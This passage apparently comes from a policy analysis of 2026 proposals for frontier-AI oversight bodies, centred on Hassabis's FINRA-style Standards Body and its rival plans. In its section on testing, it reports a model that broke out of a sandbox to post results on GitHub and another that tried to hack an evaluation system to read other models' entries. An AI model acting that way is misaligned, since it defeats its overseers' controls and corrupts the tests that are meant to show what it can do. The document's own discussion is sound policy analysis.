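The labs also had commercial reasons to want settled rules. Anthropic, which investors valued at $965 billion in May, had filed to go public, and Bove notes that the government could put that plan at risk by turning off the company's models. The US government had rejected licensing in principle, then twice had to improvise something close to it. A permanent testing body would give the labs settled rules and spare the government from improvising again, but there were several designs to choose from.

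### Amodei's plan for a federal agency

Amodei argued for the strongest government powers on 10 June, two days before the government used the powers it already had against him. He wanted Congress to require outside tests of the most powerful models, covering cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and AI that automates research and so speeds up the other three. He based the idea on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies new types of aircraft before they carry passengers. The Decoder reports that qualified third parties would do the testing and that a government agency could block a model or pull it from the market.

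The plan would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, at companies that earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* gives these figures and adds that fines would depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with each violation. The computing threshold is a tenth of the 10²⁶ that Thomas would use, but the financial conditions would exempt small companies.

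Accounts differ on whether the agency would have its full powers at once. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* describes a power to block releases "from Day 1". But Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says policymakers "could begin with a lighter-touch approach", so Amodei may want the veto eventually without insisting on it from the start. Both the testing requirement and the veto would need a statute, since the June order authorises neither.

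Developers would bear much of the cost. Anthropic's detailed framework (2026) would have them test their models, show how they had reduced the risks and publish the results. The agency would presumably need money from Congress, as CAISI does. The rules would cover a foreign developer that offered a large enough model in the United States, but the agency would have no say over what that developer released elsewhere.

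The government's action against Fable could have embarrassed Amodei, who had just asked for a power to stop dangerous releases. Anthropic replied that it still wanted that power to exist, under a law with a transparent and fair process "grounded in technical facts". That position is consistent, but it depends on the agency staying within the law's limits under a president who dislikes the company being regulated. Thomas doubts that any federal agency can now be independent enough to do that.

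### Thomas's self-regulatory organisation

Mark Thomas, a Harvard Law School graduate who has worked at the White House's budget office, was the first of these authors to propose a FINRA for AI. In April he called for the federal government to regulate AI through a self-regulatory organisation under its supervision. He worked out the details in the July article already described, which appeared after Hassabis's essay, so those details cannot have influenced the other plans.

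Thomas argues for a private body because, after the Supreme Court case *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will. He argues that any agency that regulates AI will therefore follow the politics of the White House, whereas a president could not remove the board of a private non-profit in the same way. He would have the board approve rules and judge disputes, under a government supervisor built out of CAISI.

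The board would have two or three more independent members than industry members. An independent candidate would need the support of a majority of the industry governors and a majority of the sitting independents, a requirement meant to keep out both company loyalists and people the labs would refuse to work with. Thomas also expects that an industry body left to itself would write only the minimum the law requires. Under his plan, the supervisor could set a deadline for a rule on a given subject and impose its own if the body failed to produce an adequate one.

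Until Congress made membership compulsory, the government could refuse to buy AI from companies that ignored the voluntary standards. Thomas's charge falls on providers of computing power, so running foreign models on American machines would help fund the system.

Thomas gives foreign models more attention than the other planners do. Under his plan, cloud companies and resellers could not offer a closed foreign model, whose developer keeps its inner workings private, until the organisation had certified the version sold in America. Open-weight models are harder to control because anyone can download and run them, and their makers have no reason to cooperate. Thomas would therefore put the duty on American businesses that use these models. They could deploy only those on a government register, and would have to declare that they had not weakened the safeguards. He accepts that this would do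 little to stop a determined individual from downloading and using a model, but thinks businesses account for most of the use and much of the risk.

### Google's FARO

Hassabis's employer, Google, adopted the FINRA comparison a month before he did. *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), Google's June white paper, calls for a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO. The labs would fund it and a federal department would supervise it; the paper suggests Commerce, Treasury or Energy. FARO could pay market salaries, and its staff could hold the security clearances needed to work on weapons risks. The paper draws on Google DeepMind's internal safety rules, so the July essay was less of a solo effort than it may have looked.

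Any company with a frontier model would become a member. Google would use 10²⁶ operations as a temporary threshold and promptly replace it with a test of whether a model can give serious help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The organization's board would combine independent directors with industry representatives. The paper does not specify which group would have the majority or how the labs would divide the cost. Thomas says the choice of majority may be the most important one in the design.

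FARO's first requirements would be light. Each lab would publish its own safety framework, and an outside auditor would check once a year whether the lab had followed it. A lab with a weak framework could therefore pass easily. Labs could correct problems before the auditor finished the report, which would stay confidential. Before releasing a substantially new model, a lab would confirm to FARO that it had kept to its framework. Models would be tested against common standards once those standards existed.

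The white paper is vague about when any of this would become compulsory. It describes existing self-regulators as bodies whose rules bind their members, subject to a government veto, which suggests that FARO's rules would too. But its list of precedents includes the American Medical Association, which doctors can choose not to join and which does not license them, since state boards do that. A voluntary association of that kind would be very different from a regulator like FINRA, and labs would find it much easier to accept.

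Google proposes reciprocal agreements with the United States under which other governments would accept FARO's verification of a model instead of testing it again. This would suit American exporters. Thomas reads the proposal as a two-way arrangement in which each country tests its own companies' models and accepts the others' results, and he considers it the best long-term answer. It is unlikely to work for Chinese models, because governments would have to trust each other's testers.

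### Altman's international forum

OpenAI put forward two plans at different levels. Its domestic framework, from early June, would have an official evaluator examine frontier models, but without the power to stop a release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) contrasts this with Anthropic's plan and notes that most of what the system would need, including the institutions to do the assessments, did not yet exist.

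Altman's international plan appeared in the Financial Times on 1 July. He proposed a US-led forum that would set standards, assess the abilities and risks of AI systems, and make the technology available to countries and companies that followed the rules. Its members would be government representatives and independent technical experts, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). He modelled it on international aviation standards and the IAEA. Earlier in the year, he had told an AI summit in India that the world might need something like the IAEA that could respond quickly as circumstances changed.

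The forum would certify both countries and companies, using access to frontier models and markets as an incentive to join. Participation would be voluntary, but those who stayed out could lose access to the best American AI. If the forum were funded like the IAEA, member governments would pay for it.

This arrangement reaches further abroad than any of the domestic plans because it could hold governments to standards for what happens on their own territory. It would work best on countries that have no frontier labs and want to buy from those that do. China has its own labs, which release capable open-weight models, so a threat to withhold American models would be less effective against China and anyone willing to use Chinese ones. American leadership could also deter governments that had just seen Washington cut off every foreign user of Fable 5 in one evening. Altman's offer of reliable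 access in return for good behaviour would be worth little to them if the Commerce Department could withdraw that access by letter.

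## The proposal of 14 July 2026, step by step

Hassabis published his essay thirteen days after Altman's article and five days after OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public. It is short, with only seven paragraphs on the design of the Standards Body. Thomas, in Lawfare, calls it a personal essay, which distinguishes it from Google's white paper of the month before. Hassabis nevertheless signed the essay as chief executive of Google DeepMind. Most of the plan describes what the United States "could" do, and it leaves out many details that a law would have to settle.

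### Why he wants a new body

Hassabis thinks AGI is probably a few years away and might have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed. Companies and countries are racing to build it, and in his view "advances on the frontier are outpacing our understanding of the technology". He says frontier models already cause problems for cybersecurity, and that nuclear and biological threats may follow soon. Later, he expects, people will need ways to keep control of AI systems that act independently and improve themselves. He is confident that researchers can solve the technical problems if they give themselves "the time and space", but he thinks they are not doing so.

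Most of the plan would help people understand the models. Only one clause, on a coordinated slowdown, would give them much more time.

Hassabis writes in the essay that experts disagree and the stakes are high, but he never uses the word "extinction", which was the subject of the statement he signed in 2023. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, a commentary on the essay, includes a blunter version from Aaron Scher, who says some experts put the chance that AI kills everyone at 5% and others at 40% or 90%. A reader without this background could mistake the Standards Body for ordinary product regulation.

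### Legal form, board and funding

Hassabis suggests that the United States could model the body on "a federally overseen public-private partnership or self-regulatory organisation", and gives FINRA as his example. A self-regulatory organisation can bind its members, whereas a public-private partnership may be only a contract under which a company and an agency share the work. Either would do for voluntary testing, but a compulsory test must be backed by law.

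He does not name the agency that would supervise the body, although Google had suggested three possible supervisors in June. He also does not say whether Congress would have to create the body, or whether Frontier Labs would have to join.

In the essay, Hassabis writes that the board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI, meaning developers who publish their models for others to use. He gives no numbers and does not mention seats for the labs. SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body* (2026) goes further than he did by describing a board made up of only those two groups.

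In his interview with Axios, Hassabis added that independent members would hold a majority of the board's seats. They would include winners of the Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computer science. Industry, government and the open-source community would also have seats. An independent majority would be slightly more than the share held by FINRA's public governors, who had exactly half the seats in August 2026. Government seats would be a bigger departure, since FINRA's board has none.

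Hassabis does not say who would choose the members or what would count as independent. A rule like FINRA's against material business ties could exclude some of the people he has in mind. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award, announced an AI startup around the time of the essay, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says "nobody in the world knows what happens next"*. Yann LeCun, another Turing Award winner, quarrelled publicly with Hassabis in December 2025 after calling the idea of general intelligence based on language models "complete BS". Whoever appointed the experts would therefore influence how seriously the board took the prospect of AGI.

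Hassabis wants "substantial" funding, mostly from industry, so that the body can hire first-rate engineers and pay for the computing power for large-scale tests. He does not say who would pay the rest, how companies would split the cost, or whether cloud and chip companies would contribute along with the labs. At Thomas's estimate of about $1 million a year for a good AI engineer, a staff of 200 would cost $200 million a year, not counting computing. Six labs splitting that equally would each pay about $33 million a year, a small sum for companies of their size. Keeping them paying would be harder, because during the voluntary stage a lab that disliked its results could presumably stop, and the body would lose a sixth of its income.

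For tests that bear on national security, the body would work with federal agencies and the US national laboratories. The laboratories belong to the Department of Energy, and some design nuclear weapons. Their scientists can tell whether a model's answer about a weapon is right, which an outside tester without classified knowledge often cannot do. Hassabis names neither CAISI nor the NSA, and he does not explain how his review would fit with the one in the June order. A lab might have to give the same model to two sets of testers. By contrast, Google's white paper specifies that its FARO would add to the government's early access to models with advanced hacking abilities, not replace it.

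### Which models would count as frontier

The Standards Body would choose benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks used to score models. A model that passed certain thresholds would be "Frontier-class", and an organisation with such a model would be a Frontier Lab. The proposal has no stopgap like Google's temporary computing threshold, so no company could know whether the plan covered it until the body had agreed on its benchmarks.

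A developer knows how much computation it is using during training, but learns a model's scores only by running the tests. Hassabis does not say who would run them or when. If developers tested their own models, a developer that wanted to avoid a review could test its model half-heartedly and report a low score.

He expects labs to want the designation, and told Axios that frontier status would be "a pretty nice, prestige kind of asset to have". It could plausibly help a young company attract investors, but would probably appeal less to OpenAI or Anthropic, which are already well known as leading labs, especially once the label brings a compulsory exam.

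Hassabis also wants the body to update the thresholds regularly "to keep pace with evolving AI capabilities", and the effect depends on how it does so. Suppose a hacking benchmark has 200 tasks and the body sets the threshold at 120. In the first year, three models pass it. Two years later, thirty do. If the body raises the threshold to 170 to keep the group small, a new model that scores 130 avoids review, even though it hacks better than some of the models reviewed in the first year. If the threshold stays at 120, the body has to test ten times as many models, including some from small companies. Hassabis does not say whether "frontier" should mean the best models of the day or any model above a fixed level of danger.

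Frontier Labs would be "encouraged" to follow certain practices, including publishing model cards (documents describing how a model works and how it performed in tests), protecting their systems against intruders, vetting key staff, and putting enough money and people into safety research. The essay does not make these practices compulsory, even in the second stage, when the law would require a model to pass its assessment. That assessment might miss a lab with careless security if its new model was harmless, while the annual audits in Google's plan might catch it.

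### From a voluntary review to a required pass

In the first stage, Frontier Labs would voluntarily share their models for review "up to 30 days before release". Axios and The Star's *After Mythos saga, Google AI boss wants US-led global watchdog* (2026) kept the phrase "up to". ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* and Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026) omitted it, giving the period as 30 days, and Kahn wrote "at least 30 days".

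Hassabis's version sets 30 days as the maximum, so a lab that handed over its model on a Friday for a Monday launch would comply, whereas Kahn's version would always give testers a month. Hassabis may have taken the figure from the June order, which also gives the government up to 30 days. Even a month is not long, given that the dispute over a single jailbreak kept Fable 5 offline for nineteen days.

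Hassabis does not explain what it means to share a model. Testers who want to know the worst a model can do need a version that does not refuse dangerous requests. They need the finished product, with its safeguards on, to find out whether those safeguards work. The labs might provide both, or only the finished product. He also leaves open whether the body would publish its findings, and whether a lab should postpone its launch if testers found something serious on the last day.

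The second stage would begin once the assessment had proved "effective and robust". Then "formalisation could quickly follow", and a Frontier Model would have to pass the assessment before anyone could deploy it in the US market. The Star reports that compliance "would become mandatory", which is firmer than Hassabis's "could". He sets no date and does not say who would decide that the tests were good enough, though it might be the body itself, its supervisor or Congress. The labs would have an interest in that decision, because a long trial period would delay a binding test.

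It is also unclear what evidence would settle the matter. A good assessment catches dangerous models and lets safe ones through. During the voluntary stage, the body could compare its results with the problems users found after release to see how many its testers had missed. This might work well for hacking, because people look for software flaws all the time. It would show very little about biological weapons, because years without an attack could mean either that the tests worked or that nobody had tried.

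The largest gap in the second stage is that it doesn't define a pass. A model that scores high on a biology benchmark is more useful both to a vaccine researcher and to someone who wants to make a weapon, so the body could not simply require high or low scores. It might limit dangerous abilities, or allow any ability as long as the safeguards held up. The second rule would need a limit on how many jailbreaks to tolerate, because allowing none might keep every frontier model off the market, as Anthropic argued in June.

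Hassabis does not mention penalties for a lab that releases a model without a pass, or a right of appeal like the one brokers have at FINRA. After release, labs would "work with the Standards Body to address any critical post-release vulnerabilities", but he does not give the body the power to withdraw a model, a power that Amodei's proposed federal agency would have.

Hassabis told Axios that setting up the body should take "months", and that he would ideally have it operating "before year-end". He also told Axios that within 18 months, by January 2028, open-source models could have dangerous capabilities that no government could control. He meant both today's hacking abilities, which he called "warning shots", and much graver biological and nuclear ones. If the body had opened at the end of 2026, it would have had about a year to write its tests, try them on volunteers, prove that they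 worked and get a compulsory rule into force before such models could appear. Congress would probably have had to pass a law in that time too.

### What the testers would look for

The assessments would cover cybersecurity, biological threats and "other high-risk domains", a category Hassabis does not define. It presumably includes nuclear weapons, since he lists them among the coming dangers.

He also wants tests for AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own by running programs and using websites. Testers could look for "attempts to bypass safety guardrails or signs of deception". In the same newsletter as the FINRA proposal, Kahn describes an example that OpenAI disclosed within a week of the essay. The company was testing an unreleased model in a sandbox, a computer environment sealed off from the wider internet. The model had conflicting instructions about where to post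 the results of an experiment, and one of them named GitHub, a website where programmers share code. It spent an hour finding weaknesses in the sandbox, broke out and posted the results on GitHub. OpenAI concluded that it had to monitor an agent over a whole task, because steps that each look innocent can add up to something harmful. A Standards Body would face the same problem, and long tasks take up more of a 30-day window than a list of questions does.

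The tests would also confirm that labs put digital watermarks in AI-generated images, so that software can recognise them later, and that their models produce "human-readable output tokens". Tokens are the words and pieces of words that a language model generates one after another. Many models write out their reasoning in this form before they answer, and investigators can check it for signs that a model is planning to cheat. They would lose this evidence if a lab trained a model to reason in a form that people could not read. Hassabis does not say whether a model could fail the tests for lack of a watermark, which is a much smaller problem than help with a biological weapon.

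The body would revise its evaluations "perhaps quarterly to start". It would retire benchmarks that were out of date or saturated, meaning that nearly all new models scored too close to full marks to be told apart. SiliconANGLE reports that the updates could become more frequent over time, but Hassabis wrote only that quarterly was a starting point, so they could also become less frequent. Frequent changes would make models harder to compare, because one released in March and another in May might have taken different tests. Hassabis does not say whether a model already on sale would have to take the new tests, or whether a lab that improved an existing model would need another review. The second question would arise almost immediately, because labs update their products often.

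At first, the body would write its tests in consultation with the labs. Later, it should be able to write held-out tests, which it would keep secret from them. This is meant to prevent overfitting, where a model does well on a particular set of questions because its training prepared it for them. If a lab knows the 50 prompts that testers will use to ask for help with a pathogen, it can train the model to refuse those 50 and pass, even though the model still answers a slightly reworded request. If the prompts are secret, the lab has to make the model refuse such requests in general.

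Test material may also have to be kept secret from the model being tested. In another case that OpenAI disclosed, a model submitting solutions to evaluation software found that other models had private, successful entries, and looked for a way to hack into the system and read them.

Hassabis says only that the body should "eventually" be able to produce its own tests. He does not make this a condition for the second stage, so the law could require models to pass tests that their makers had helped to write. Waiting for held-out tests would avoid that, but it could take much of the year that his timetable allows.

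Outside auditors could help with the assessments and with new benchmarks. Hassabis proposes that the body work with the government to "promote an ecosystem" of auditors, but does not say who would license or pay them. Under Google's plan, the labs would hire their own auditors.

### The coordinated slowdown

The body's work could be "ratcheted up" if the situation became serious enough, to the point of "coordinating a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs if deemed necessary". This is the only part of the plan that would directly affect AI development, as the rest concerns models that are nearly ready to sell and the practices of the companies that make them.

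Constantin (2026), in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*, describes a watchdog with "the power to hit pause". Hassabis speaks of coordinating a slowdown, which is weaker. The body might only bring the labs together and help them agree, and he does not give it the right to order a slowdown. Even so, a trusted go-between could ease the prisoners' dilemma he had described at Stanford by letting all the labs slow down at once.

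Such an agreement would need checking, because a lab that secretly carried on would gain months on its rivals. Testing finished models would not reveal this, so the body would have to know what the labs were training, perhaps by monitoring their data centres. The essay does not discuss this. It also does not specify what the labs would slow down (the size of their training runs, for example, or the number of releases), for how long, or who would decide that a slowdown was necessary. Competitors that agree to hold back their products can break antitrust law, so the labs would probably want explicit legal protection first.

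### Foreign models, open models and smaller developers

The framework "could apply" to frontier models from any country, whether open or closed. Hassabis stressed to Axios that he also expected danger from the big labs' future closed models, so he was not asking the government to restrain only his open-source competitors.

ITPro points out that Hassabis gives foreign companies only one reason to take part, which is that they could not otherwise sell in the United States. That would be a strong reason for a company with many American customers. Kahn thinks a strict enough test could become the world's standard, much as many countries' drug regulators rely on the FDA's decisions. But China had already called for a global AI organisation open to every country instead of one led by Washington. A Chinese lab would also have to show its unreleased model to a body that works with American security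 agencies.

The problem became practical within a week of the essay, when the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. According to Kahn, K3 almost equalled the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Benchmarks that covered those models would probably have covered K3 too.

Hassabis exempts all non-frontier models, "say from startups or academia". According to The Decoder, this sidesteps the accusation of regulatory capture, in which big companies use rules to hold back small competitors. The exemption does help, since a university lab with a modest model would have no paperwork. However, it depends on the model's scores, not the size of its maker. A startup with 30 employees would be a Frontier Lab if its model scored high enough, and Google could release a small, weak model without a review. Amodei's plan instead exempts companies below certain levels of revenue and research spending.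 Hassabis also does not say who would be responsible when a startup retrains someone else's open frontier model and sells the result.

Hassabis hopes the American scheme will eventually become "a strong starting point for creating shared international standards" and prompt other countries to agree on how to handle the worst risks while giving everyone access to the benefits. He proposes no treaty, organisation or deadline for this, and nothing as definite as the reciprocal agreements in Google's white paper.

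### Three invented models in both stages

Three hypothetical models all score above the frontier thresholds. An American lab sells Clerk to offices as an assistant. A lab outside the United States plans to publish Commons as an open-weight model. Another American lab uses Foreman to write its code and run its experiments, and has no plans to let anyone else use it.

The plan fits the case of Clerk best. In the voluntary stage, the lab that made Clerk gives the testers access ten days before the launch. On the eighth day, the testers find that a user can get help with a dangerous pathogen by splitting the request into harmless-looking pieces. The lab can fix the weakness, postpone the launch or go ahead, and the plan sets no penalty for going ahead. The body could perhaps embarrass the lab by publishing the finding, if its rules allowed that.

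In the compulsory stage, Clerk cannot go on sale in the United States until it passes. Nobody has written the standard that would determine whether this one weakness is enough to fail it. The lab could meanwhile launch Clerk in Europe, since the requirement covers only the US market. If Clerk passes and a customer discovers a worse weakness three months later, the lab is supposed to work with the body on a repair. Because Clerk runs on the lab's own computers, the repair reaches every user at once.

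The makers of Commons have less reason to volunteer. They might like the prestige of being a Frontier Lab, but they would have to let an American body examine their model before their competitors at home had seen it. If they decline, they can publish the files whenever they like.

Once the test is compulsory, Commons cannot legally enter the American market without passing it. The lab could still put the model on a website abroad, and an American company could download it and build a product on it. Hassabis does not say whether the company, the lab or the website would then have broken the rule. A law could forbid American businesses from using the model, as Thomas's register would, but a person with enough computing power could still run it at home.

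Even if Commons passed, anyone who downloaded it could retrain it to remove its refusals, so testers who examined only the published version would underestimate the danger. If new tests in the next quarter showed that Commons was dangerous, its makers could correct the files on their website but not the copies people had already downloaded. The review before release is therefore the only one that can prevent much harm from an open model, and the plan allows at most 30 days for it.

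Foreman does not come up for review in the first stage, because its lab has set no release date from which to count back 30 days. It does not come up for review in the second stage either, as long as "deployed in the US market" has its ordinary meaning and excludes a company's use of its own model. Yet Foreman could be the most powerful of the three models, and because it helps to build its successor, it is close to the self-improving systems that Hassabis warns about near the start of the essay.

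The plan might still affect Foreman in two ways. An organisation becomes a Frontier Lab by having a model that meets the benchmarks, and Hassabis does not say the model must have been released. Foreman's lab could therefore come under the recommended practices, including strong cybersecurity and the vetting of key staff. A coordinated slowdown could also cover the lab's research. Both depend on the body knowing that Foreman exists, and Hassabis does not require labs to report the models they keep to themselves. The model that broke out of OpenAI's sandbox was internal, and outsiders learned of it because OpenAI chose to publish an account.

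## Talks with officials and technology leaders, summer 2026

Hassabis sought support for his plan well before he published it. He has described some of the talks, but the officials' names come mostly from people who spoke to reporters anonymously.

| When | Whom he met or briefed | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| By 26 May | Heads of other top labs | Hassabis, on the record |
| 17 June | Trump, three cabinet members and foreign leaders, at a G7 lunch | Axios' report of an official event |
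| Early summer | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House adviser Michael Kratsios | Unnamed sources of the Wall Street Journal |
| The months before 14 July | The Trump administration, lab leaders and European officials | Axios; Hassabis confirmed the talks with the administration |
| Week of 20 July | Policymakers in Washington | Bloomberg, before the visit |
| The weeks before 5 August | US officials and heads of other labs | Unnamed sources of the Wall Street Journal |

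### Before the essay

On 14 July Axios reported that Hassabis had spent months briefing the administration, other lab leaders and European officials. On the record, he said of his talks with the administration, "The noises I've been hearing are very positive," but he did not name an official or mention any promises.

The timing is plausible, since Hassabis had already mentioned talks with other lab heads in May. The European talks are the least documented. Axios does not say which governments or institutions the officials worked for. Hassabis would need European support for his American scheme to grow into a set of international standards.

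The Wall Street Journal named two of the American officials on 12 August. According to the summary in 凤凰网科技, the newspaper's unnamed sources said that Hassabis had discussed parts of his plan early in the summer with Bessent and with Kratsios, one of Trump's senior technology advisers. The summary does not report how either man responded. Hassabis did not answer the newspaper's request for comment. A Google spokesperson praised his suitability for work on AI safety but, in the quoted remarks, neither confirmed nor denied the discussions. The two names come from anonymous sources, but Hassabis himself told Axios that he was talking to the administration.

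Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* notes that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent did not directly oversee AI testing, but *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis et al., 2026) describes his "outsize role" in drafting the June order. Its unnamed sources said he feared for critical infrastructure and the financial system after the arrival of Mythos, and thought that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was moving too slowly. Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved.

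In June, Amazon took its concerns about the safety of Anthropic's models to Bessent. He also had an ally in Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff, who did not usually deal with AI day to day. She was receptive to his worries about what Mythos could do to the financial sector and helped reopen communication with Anthropic. A source told Axios that private companies trusted Bessent as "a sober actor". That made him a sensible official to win over to the idea of an industry-funded regulator.

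On 17 June, five days after the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic, Trump attended a working lunch on AI at the G7 summit in France with Bessent, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Hassabis and Sam Altman were also there, as was Anthropic. They discussed an American-led effort to coordinate AI standards around the world, according to Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026). Lutnick, who had signed the letter, also led meetings at the summit about giving more people access to advanced models.

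The date of the lunch is consistent with the Wall Street Journal's "early summer", but neither account connects the lunch with the private talks. A lunch with the president and several foreign leaders would also have been a poor setting for working out who should sit on a regulator's board.

### The comparison with the IAEA

Hassabis told Axios that the heads of the other major labs broadly agreed with him. "This is where the industry needs to go," he said. He was describing his competitors' views, though, and Amodei and Altman had just published rival plans.

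The Wall Street Journal's unnamed sources said that Hassabis had likened the proposed organisation to the IAEA, the nuclear agency, when talking to his peers. The account in 凤凰网科技 does not quote him, date the remark or name anyone who heard it, and it does not report that he used the comparison when speaking to Bessent or Kratsios.

Hassabis may well have made the comparison to the IAEA. He and Altman had both used it in public before, so lab leaders already knew it. It is harder to establish what he meant. In 2025 he had meant a monitor of unsafe projects, but the Chinese summary describes the IAEA as a watchdog that promotes cooperation on nuclear energy. If the newspaper's sources thought of it that way, Hassabis may only have been telling his rivals that they could compete and still share safety practices.

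The same sources said the organisation would set safety mechanisms and best practices for developing AGI, which is a broader task than testing finished products. That task would suit either model, because under the essay's proposal Frontier Labs would also be asked to follow recommended practices on security and staffing.

The difference in audience may explain the two comparisons. FINRA is a familiar American institution that Congress and the SEC know how to supervise, which makes it a useful example to give officials who have rejected licensing. An AI lab head worried about losing control of AGI would probably find a nuclear inspectorate a more natural parallel than a regulator of stockbrokers. Hassabis could have used both comparisons without having two plans. In the account, he does not propose a treaty, member governments or inspectors in data centres, so the reported remark is weak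 evidence that he was privately working towards a real IAEA equivalent.

### Praise from the industry

The public response to the essay was unusually warm for the industry. It began on the day of publication, when Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, called the essay "an important piece" in a post on X and asked for "more of this kind of thinking". He said the goal was a range of frontier models that promoted innovation and choice "while avoiding any one model drop that breaks the world". By "drop" he meant a release, so he was endorsing the main purpose of the Standards Body, though his post did not mention the body itself, FINRA, or a test that a model would have to pass.

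Elon Musk followed a day later. Benzinga's *Elon Musk Just Agreed With Google* quotes him calling the plan "a thoughtful framework overall and certainly a good starting point for discussions". This was a change of tone. Musk had helped start OpenAI and later xAI partly because he feared that Google would control extremely powerful AI, as Kahn points out, and in May he had lobbied against the June order. Calling the plan a starting point still left him free to oppose any of its details later.

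Altman also called the proposal "thoughtful". Mustafa Suleyman endorsed the idea, though Kahn does not quote him. Suleyman had co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis and now ran the AI division at Microsoft, Nadella's company.

Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, responded for the company. Axios reports that he called the framework "excellent", but his full post, which *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* reproduces, is a little more reserved. Clark wrote that everyone at the frontier of AI now agreed that third parties should test AI systems and use the results to develop standards that inform policy, and that it was "excellent to see" Hassabis laying out a framework for doing so. He welcomed the fact that a rival had produced a plan, but did not say that Anthropic preferred it to Amodei's federal agency.

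Other praise came from people whose companies had little at stake. The Information lists Jack Dorsey of the payments company Block; the actor and investor Ashton Kutcher, who wrote "agreed"; and the investor Chamath Palihapitiya, who found the proposal "well reasoned". Kahn adds Aaron Levie of Box, which stores companies' files online. Neither Block nor Box is a leading developer of frontier models, so neither would expect to hand one over for testing. Brian Armstrong of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase disagreed with the proposal because he thought existing laws and incentives were enough, according to *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*.

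None of these reported statements was a promise to take part. A lab could have committed itself by offering to submit its next model, pay a share of the costs or delay a launch if the testers found something dangerous. Google, Microsoft, xAI and Anthropic had all recently made promises of this kind to the government, but those involved an agency that already existed. The Standards Body had no office, budget or rules, so labs could not yet join it. Still, Martin Peers, the Information journalist who compiled the praise for the essay, warned that the compliments "won't get us far".

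Hassabis's reputation partly explains the reception. Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis emerges as unifying voice for the AI industry* (2026) argues that the message needed an "unassailable messenger". Critics had portrayed Altman as a mercenary and accused Amodei of spreading fear, while Hassabis had a Nobel Prize and lived in London, away from Silicon Valley's feuds. The labs also had their own reasons to like the idea after a month in which the government had blocked one company's models and delayed another's. The essay did not specify what would count as a pass or how the costs would be shared, so they could approve of it without giving anything up.

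### David Sacks's approval and later warning

The most politically useful praise came from David Sacks, who still advised Trump on technology. Sacks had generally opposed anything like a licensing regime, and in May he had helped stop the first signing of the June order. According to Kahn, he now said that Hassabis's idea had merit and was better than having the government try to regulate frontier AI directly.

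Sacks was comparing two kinds of regulation, and he could prefer the industry's version without wanting either. Within days, after the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, he was complaining about controls again. He called the model "concerning" and blamed America for "tying itself in knots", in part by pushing for government approval of AI models.

On 21 August, on the podcast All-In, David Sacks attacked the FINRA idea itself, warning of a "Trojan horse of a FINRA for AI" (Benzinga, *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'*, 2026). He expected voluntary standards and tests to become law. Regulators could then hold open and closed models to the same safety standards, even though developers of open models cannot monitor their use or withdraw them after release. Open models that could not meet the standards might be "shut off".

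Hassabis had stated openly in his essay that the tests would be compulsory and would apply to open models, so "Trojan horse" was an inaccurate description of the plan. Sacks may have changed his mind in the five weeks between the two statements, or he may have always liked the idea of an industry body but disliked the law that was meant to follow it. Either way, he was not supporting the whole plan in his July comment.

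Palihapitiya also changed his emphasis on the same podcast. He had called the proposal well reasoned in July, but now warned that overly restrictive AI rules would make foreign investment in the United States "go off of a cliff". He was speaking about AI regulation in general, so the remarks do not strictly contradict each other.

### The Treasury draft

At the end of the week Hassabis published his essay, Bloomberg reported that the administration was considering an AI regulator of its own. The article, carried by Claims Journal, describes an independent regulator that would examine the safety of AI models with help from industry and report to the SEC, much as FINRA does. Bessent had helped develop the proposal, and Wiles was reviewing it. One source said Trump had not yet seen it.

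Bloomberg's sources for all of this asked not to be named because the plan was not public, and they said the draft could still change. The Treasury did not immediately respond. An unnamed White House official said only that the administration was considering multiple proposals to strengthen cybersecurity and secure America's lead in AI.

Wiles's involvement suggests that the White House took it seriously. According to Bloomberg, she usually joins a policy debate only when it could hurt the president politically and needs a lot of coordination between departments. AI now met both conditions. Kimi K3 had set off a fall in AI-related shares, and officials had sped up their work on clearer rules for the industry. The American labs were complaining that the rules kept changing, while the banks wanted protection from AI-assisted hacking. The draft was meant to satisfy both groups.

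The plan Bloomberg reported shared the most distinctive feature of Hassabis's proposal, a body modelled on FINRA. Bloomberg also found the plan more consistent with the June order's voluntary review than with the export controls on Anthropic, which puts it close to the first stage of his proposal. Further comparison is limited because the sources did not explain what the regulator would test or who would pay for it. Bloomberg does not mention two of the boldest provisions in Hassabis's essay, a compulsory pass before a model could go on sale and the power to coordinate a slowdown.

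The two plans differ most clearly over the role of Wall Street. Under the Treasury draft, financial firms and technology companies would set safety standards together. Hassabis gave the banks no particular role and wanted independent technical experts to hold most of the board's seats. Banks could be a useful counterweight to the labs, since they would be among those harmed if a lab released a model that could break into their systems. But their main interest is cybersecurity, so a body they helped run might give less attention to biological weapons or to AI systems that escape human control.

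Choosing the SEC also created a problem that Hassabis had avoided by not naming a supervisor. The SEC protects investors and oversees securities markets, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had yet sold shares to the public. Its long experience of supervising a self-regulatory organisation would not help it judge the quality of a test for whether an AI model could help someone with a pathogen. Bloomberg could not determine what role the SEC would have in overseeing AI companies.

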